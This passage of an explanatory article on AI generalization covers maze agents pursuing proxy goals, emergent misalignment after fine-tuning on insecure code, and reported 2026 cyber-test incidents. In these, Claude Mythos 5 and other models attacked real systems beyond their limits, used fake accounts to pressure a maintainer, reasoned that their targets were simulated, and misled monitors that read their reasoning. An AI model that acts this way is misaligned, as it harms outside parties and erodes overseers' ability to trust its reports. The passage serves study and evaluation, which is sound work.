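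change for object B = (target − current value of A) × similarity(A, B) / similarity(A, A)

Here A is the training object. The similarities come from 55 numbers fitted to the agents' behavior. Two more set the target (about 1.43) and the starting value. All 298 agents share these 57 numbers, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights.

The table shows the results of applying this rule with the fitted similarities, assuming for simplicity that every feature starts at zero and each stage continues until the target is reached.

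| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The last row reproduces the observed patterns. After the first stage, red is already worth 0.80, so a red cross starts the second stage at 0.60 and needs to rise by only 0.83 to reach the target. The cross gets a share of this smaller rise and ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because training on red crosses does little to lower it.

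Across all the agents, again excluding near ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71 percent of pairs. When Brown and Young ignored episodes in which an agent reached neither object, accuracy was 79.03 percent. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 90 percent from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Both of the model's accuracy figures are for agents whose behavior was used to fit the 57 numbers, but its prediction error hardly rose for training histories left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than chance.

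A version of the model that used only the last goal was considerably less accurate, so earlier training matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages was 87.10 percent accurate, almost as good as the full model. Either the order has little effect on most preferences, or the model doesn't yet capture its effect properly.

The model is an assumption about inductive bias based on measurements, but to make those measurements the researchers first had to observe many similar agents outside their training support.

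### From mazes to other systems

A single agent that runs past the coin is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal. Researchers can also use small environments to study which of the goals that fit the training reward a training process tends to select, because they know the candidate goals, can design tests that distinguish them, and can retrain often.

These results may depend on details that seem minor. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once, to bias the agent toward the proxy. When they encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy when only a small share of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The 1 percent threshold therefore depends partly on how they encoded the input.

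Whether agents favor color or shape differs between studies. Langosco and colleagues' agent followed color over shape in 89 percent of trials, while Brown and Young's agents usually favored shape. Generalizing from either result would have led to a wrong prediction about the other. Both studies trained image-processing networks in mazes with the same learning algorithm, but the networks, objects and images differed.

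These experiments also don't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they suggest measuring how often it occurs when researchers vary features that stayed fixed in training. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they can't say how much the preferences would vary across repeats of the same training history. They hope to understand how the many training stages of leading AI systems shape what those systems pursue, but their 57 numbers come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. Researchers would have to measure the bias again for a language model, whose goals may not divide neatly into features like color and shape.

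## Evidence from language models in new situations

Researchers can't list every goal that fits a language model's training, and nobody knows exactly where its training support ends. To work around this, researchers can *fine-tune* a finished model, training it further on a small dataset whose contents they know completely. A question unlike anything in that dataset is outside the support of the fine-tuning data, even if the model met similar questions earlier. Other evidence comes from incidents in which a model did something harmful that nobody had planned to test.

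### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new coding requests.

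The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated the answers for harm. By its ratings, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a killer. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

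At least three functions fit the fine-tuning data.

| Function | Answer to a coding request | Answer to any other question |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Insecure code | The same as before fine-tuning |
| Broad | Insecure code | Something harmful |
| Code for everything | Insecure code | More code |

The dataset contained only coding requests, so without further assumptions, the rate of misaligned answers to other questions could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o ended up between the narrow function and the broad one. A Qwen model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions learned the third function and answered every question with code. The researchers could test it for misalignment only by framing each question as a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, so the effect doesn't depend on the safety training that commercial models receive.

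The result surprised researchers because learning the narrow function seems to require the smallest change to the model. GPT-4o already answered ordinary questions well, and nothing in the new data penalized it for continuing to do so.

### What the controls ruled out

Betley and colleagues trained other models in almost the same way to find out which part of the data mattered. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. They suggest that the apparent intent matters, because an assistant resembles a malicious person when it slips flaws into the code of someone who trusts it, but not when it supplies a requested example.

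Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Fine-tuning on insecure code had therefore done something other than remove GPT-4o's safety training.

Another dataset contained number sequences instead of code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and deleted the instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Models fine-tuned on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples. Sequences from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o had almost no such effect.

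Format also affected the insecure-code models, which gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. Even models that had seemed normal when asked in plain English did this, so a developer who tested only the plain questions would have missed their misalignment.

Other teams, whose work Betley and colleagues summarize, produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unsafe advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 percent. Another team produced it with examples of *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Reward hacking is a more worrying cause because a developer could train it into a model by accident. But most of these datasets came at least partly from language models. When one team used incorrect answers written by people, the misaligned models were also often incoherent.

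These rates come from a few questions the researchers selected, and Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But the experiments show that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves outside that task.

### Why training might favor the broad function

The leading explanation is that one pattern of activity inside the network contributes to many kinds of harmful output. Strengthening this pattern makes both insecure code and harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. One team found that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a pattern it called a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Others reduced misaligned answers by suppressing a similar pattern. These interventions are good evidence that such patterns help cause the behavior.

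The two functions may also not fit the data quite equally well. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a summary of later experiments, reports that the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. If so, training on these data slightly favors the broad function, even though both functions produce the insecure code. Different fine-tuning runs also arrived at the same internal representation of misalignment, whereas the city models' generalization depended heavily on the pretraining seed.

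Mixing good examples into the training data weakens emergent misalignment. One team found that it appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. Even a few secure examples contradict a rule of always doing harm, but misalignment still appeared when some were included, much as agents in mazes kept a proxy goal despite rare counterexamples. A smaller amount of further training on good examples also reduced misalignment, even when those examples came from another subject.

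Stopping the fine-tuning early is less promising. Qwen models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 training steps. By then they already wrote different code, but their performance on the coding task was still improving, so stopping at that point would lose much of the intended gain.

Nobody has yet shown that they can reliably predict such effects for a new kind of data. According to Intelligibberish, AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict that narrow training would cause broad misalignment. Researchers have since found that larger models are usually more susceptible, and that questions in the training format are the most revealing. These findings would help a developer who plans to fine-tune a similar model on similar data. They would help less with a new kind of data, because the explanation doesn't determine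 in advance which behaviors share an internal pattern.

### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four occurred in exercises where a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open. The exercises ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its products.

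| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it | It was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped | It was simulated, until the model concluded otherwise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional one's | It was real but part of the exercise |
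| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analyzed this in depth |

Anthropic's tests before release had found milder versions of the same behavior. For example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But the company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its limits.

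The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had a similar gap in its evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. Because they tested a different task, their result put no limit on what a model would do in a long hacking exercise.

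On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered an incident of its own. The most serious case also involved Mythos 5, which submitted a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer did not accept the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI had turned on internet access deliberately and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behavior, but it had not expected anything so severe (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026).

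### What one incident proves

One incident is enough to prove that a model can behave in a certain way. Mythos 5 passed its developer's tests and then attacked strangers, so passing those tests doesn't rule out such attacks, and any sound bound on the behavior of a model that passed them must allow for this. AISI drew a similar conclusion, calling the behavior "possible, sustained, and new" in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Willison's objection is about how surprising the behavior was, so it doesn't affect this conclusion.

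But an incident can't show how often the behavior occurs. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven runs. After identifying them, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from tasks in which the model had no reason to attack anything and no way to reach the internet. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise resembling the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The two figures differ because they describe different sets of inputs, and neither is the rate for ordinary use.

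The incidents also had different causes. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped them together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. A combined count would not estimate the chance of any one of these failures.

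UK AISI's *Incident Report* is more informative about frequency because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. It counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone as 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 percent, and it applies only to that exercise with those settings.

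### Replaying the incidents

Researchers can investigate what caused an attack by restarting the model from a point in the original transcript, changing what it has just read, and repeating this many times. These replays start from a situation that really occurred, but they also have a control group, like an experiment. They estimate how the model behaves after reaching that point. If a model reaches the point in 2 percent of runs and then always attacks, it attacks in 2 percent of runs but 100 percent of replays.

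Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. Its behavior clearly changed only when it was told outright that it had reached the public internet. It then abandoned its original route in every run, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

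A reminder of which systems the exercise covered also worked best when it was recent. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, and in 40 percent when three of the model's own steps followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of replays that AISI ran of its own incident. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, with another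 model simulating the internet.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower the rate of attack. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays, so the true rate is at least 89 percent with 95 percent confidence. When the researchers stopped and asked, the model needed only about four clarifications to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect than the clarifications, but 3 of 25 replays still ended in an attack.

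The results of the two sets of replays seem to conflict on whether a clear statement of the facts stops the model. One possible reason is that Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest result the model had read, before it had done anything harmful, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a long summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that such a difference could matter, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

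### Stated reasons and actions

In both investigations, what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation poorly predicted what it would do. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its steps.

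Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file of a kind that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Both organizations conclude that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task. Neither could say with confidence what in training caused the bias.

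In AISI's replays, five other models also often continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would harm a real person. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between the models' answers and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanations led them to conclude that the internet was simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on what the models wrote about being in a simulation and described the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such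 strong claims.

Anthropic responded to the AISI incident on October 23, the same day AISI's study appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty". It therefore doesn't dispute that the model behaved badly, but whether its newer models would behave better is a harder question.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

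Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises, each with a tempting target outside the exercise's limits. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to that target.

| Model | Runs | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
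| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

So the behavior was not limited to one transcript or one company. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 also made none, and mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. If its 300 runs were independent, the upper bound on its attack rate in such exercises would be about 1 percent. But each exercise was run three times, and if all three runs always went the same way, the bound would be about 3 percent.

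Rates also vary a lot between simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of the runs in Anthropic's simulated exercise, but attempted an attack in at most 1 percent of AISI's runs. The two teams counted somewhat different actions and used different scenarios, so a developer could not have used either figure to predict the other.

Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. AISI can't say whether the newer models have improved or have become better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. In its September assessment, Anthropic gave some evidence of improvement, since adding more alignment exercises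 to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

The no-assumption bound limits how much suspicion could have changed a model's attack rate. Suppose a model attacks in a share *h* of runs and voices suspicion in a share *s*. If we know nothing about how it would have acted in the suspicious runs had it not been suspicious, its attack rate without suspicion is between *h* − *s* and *h* + *s*, within the limits of 0 and 1. For Mythos 5, this gives 58 to 62 percent, so suspicion hardly affects the conclusion. For a model that attacked in 0.3 percent of runs and voiced suspicion in half of them, it would give 0 to 50.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and the bound on its attack rate if it took them as genuine is 0 to 100 percent. These intervals all assume that a model writes down every suspicion it acts on.

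Models can wrongly suspect that they are in a simulation. In 0.76 percent of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic, its models wrote that they were in a simulation even though the work was real, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real people. AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.
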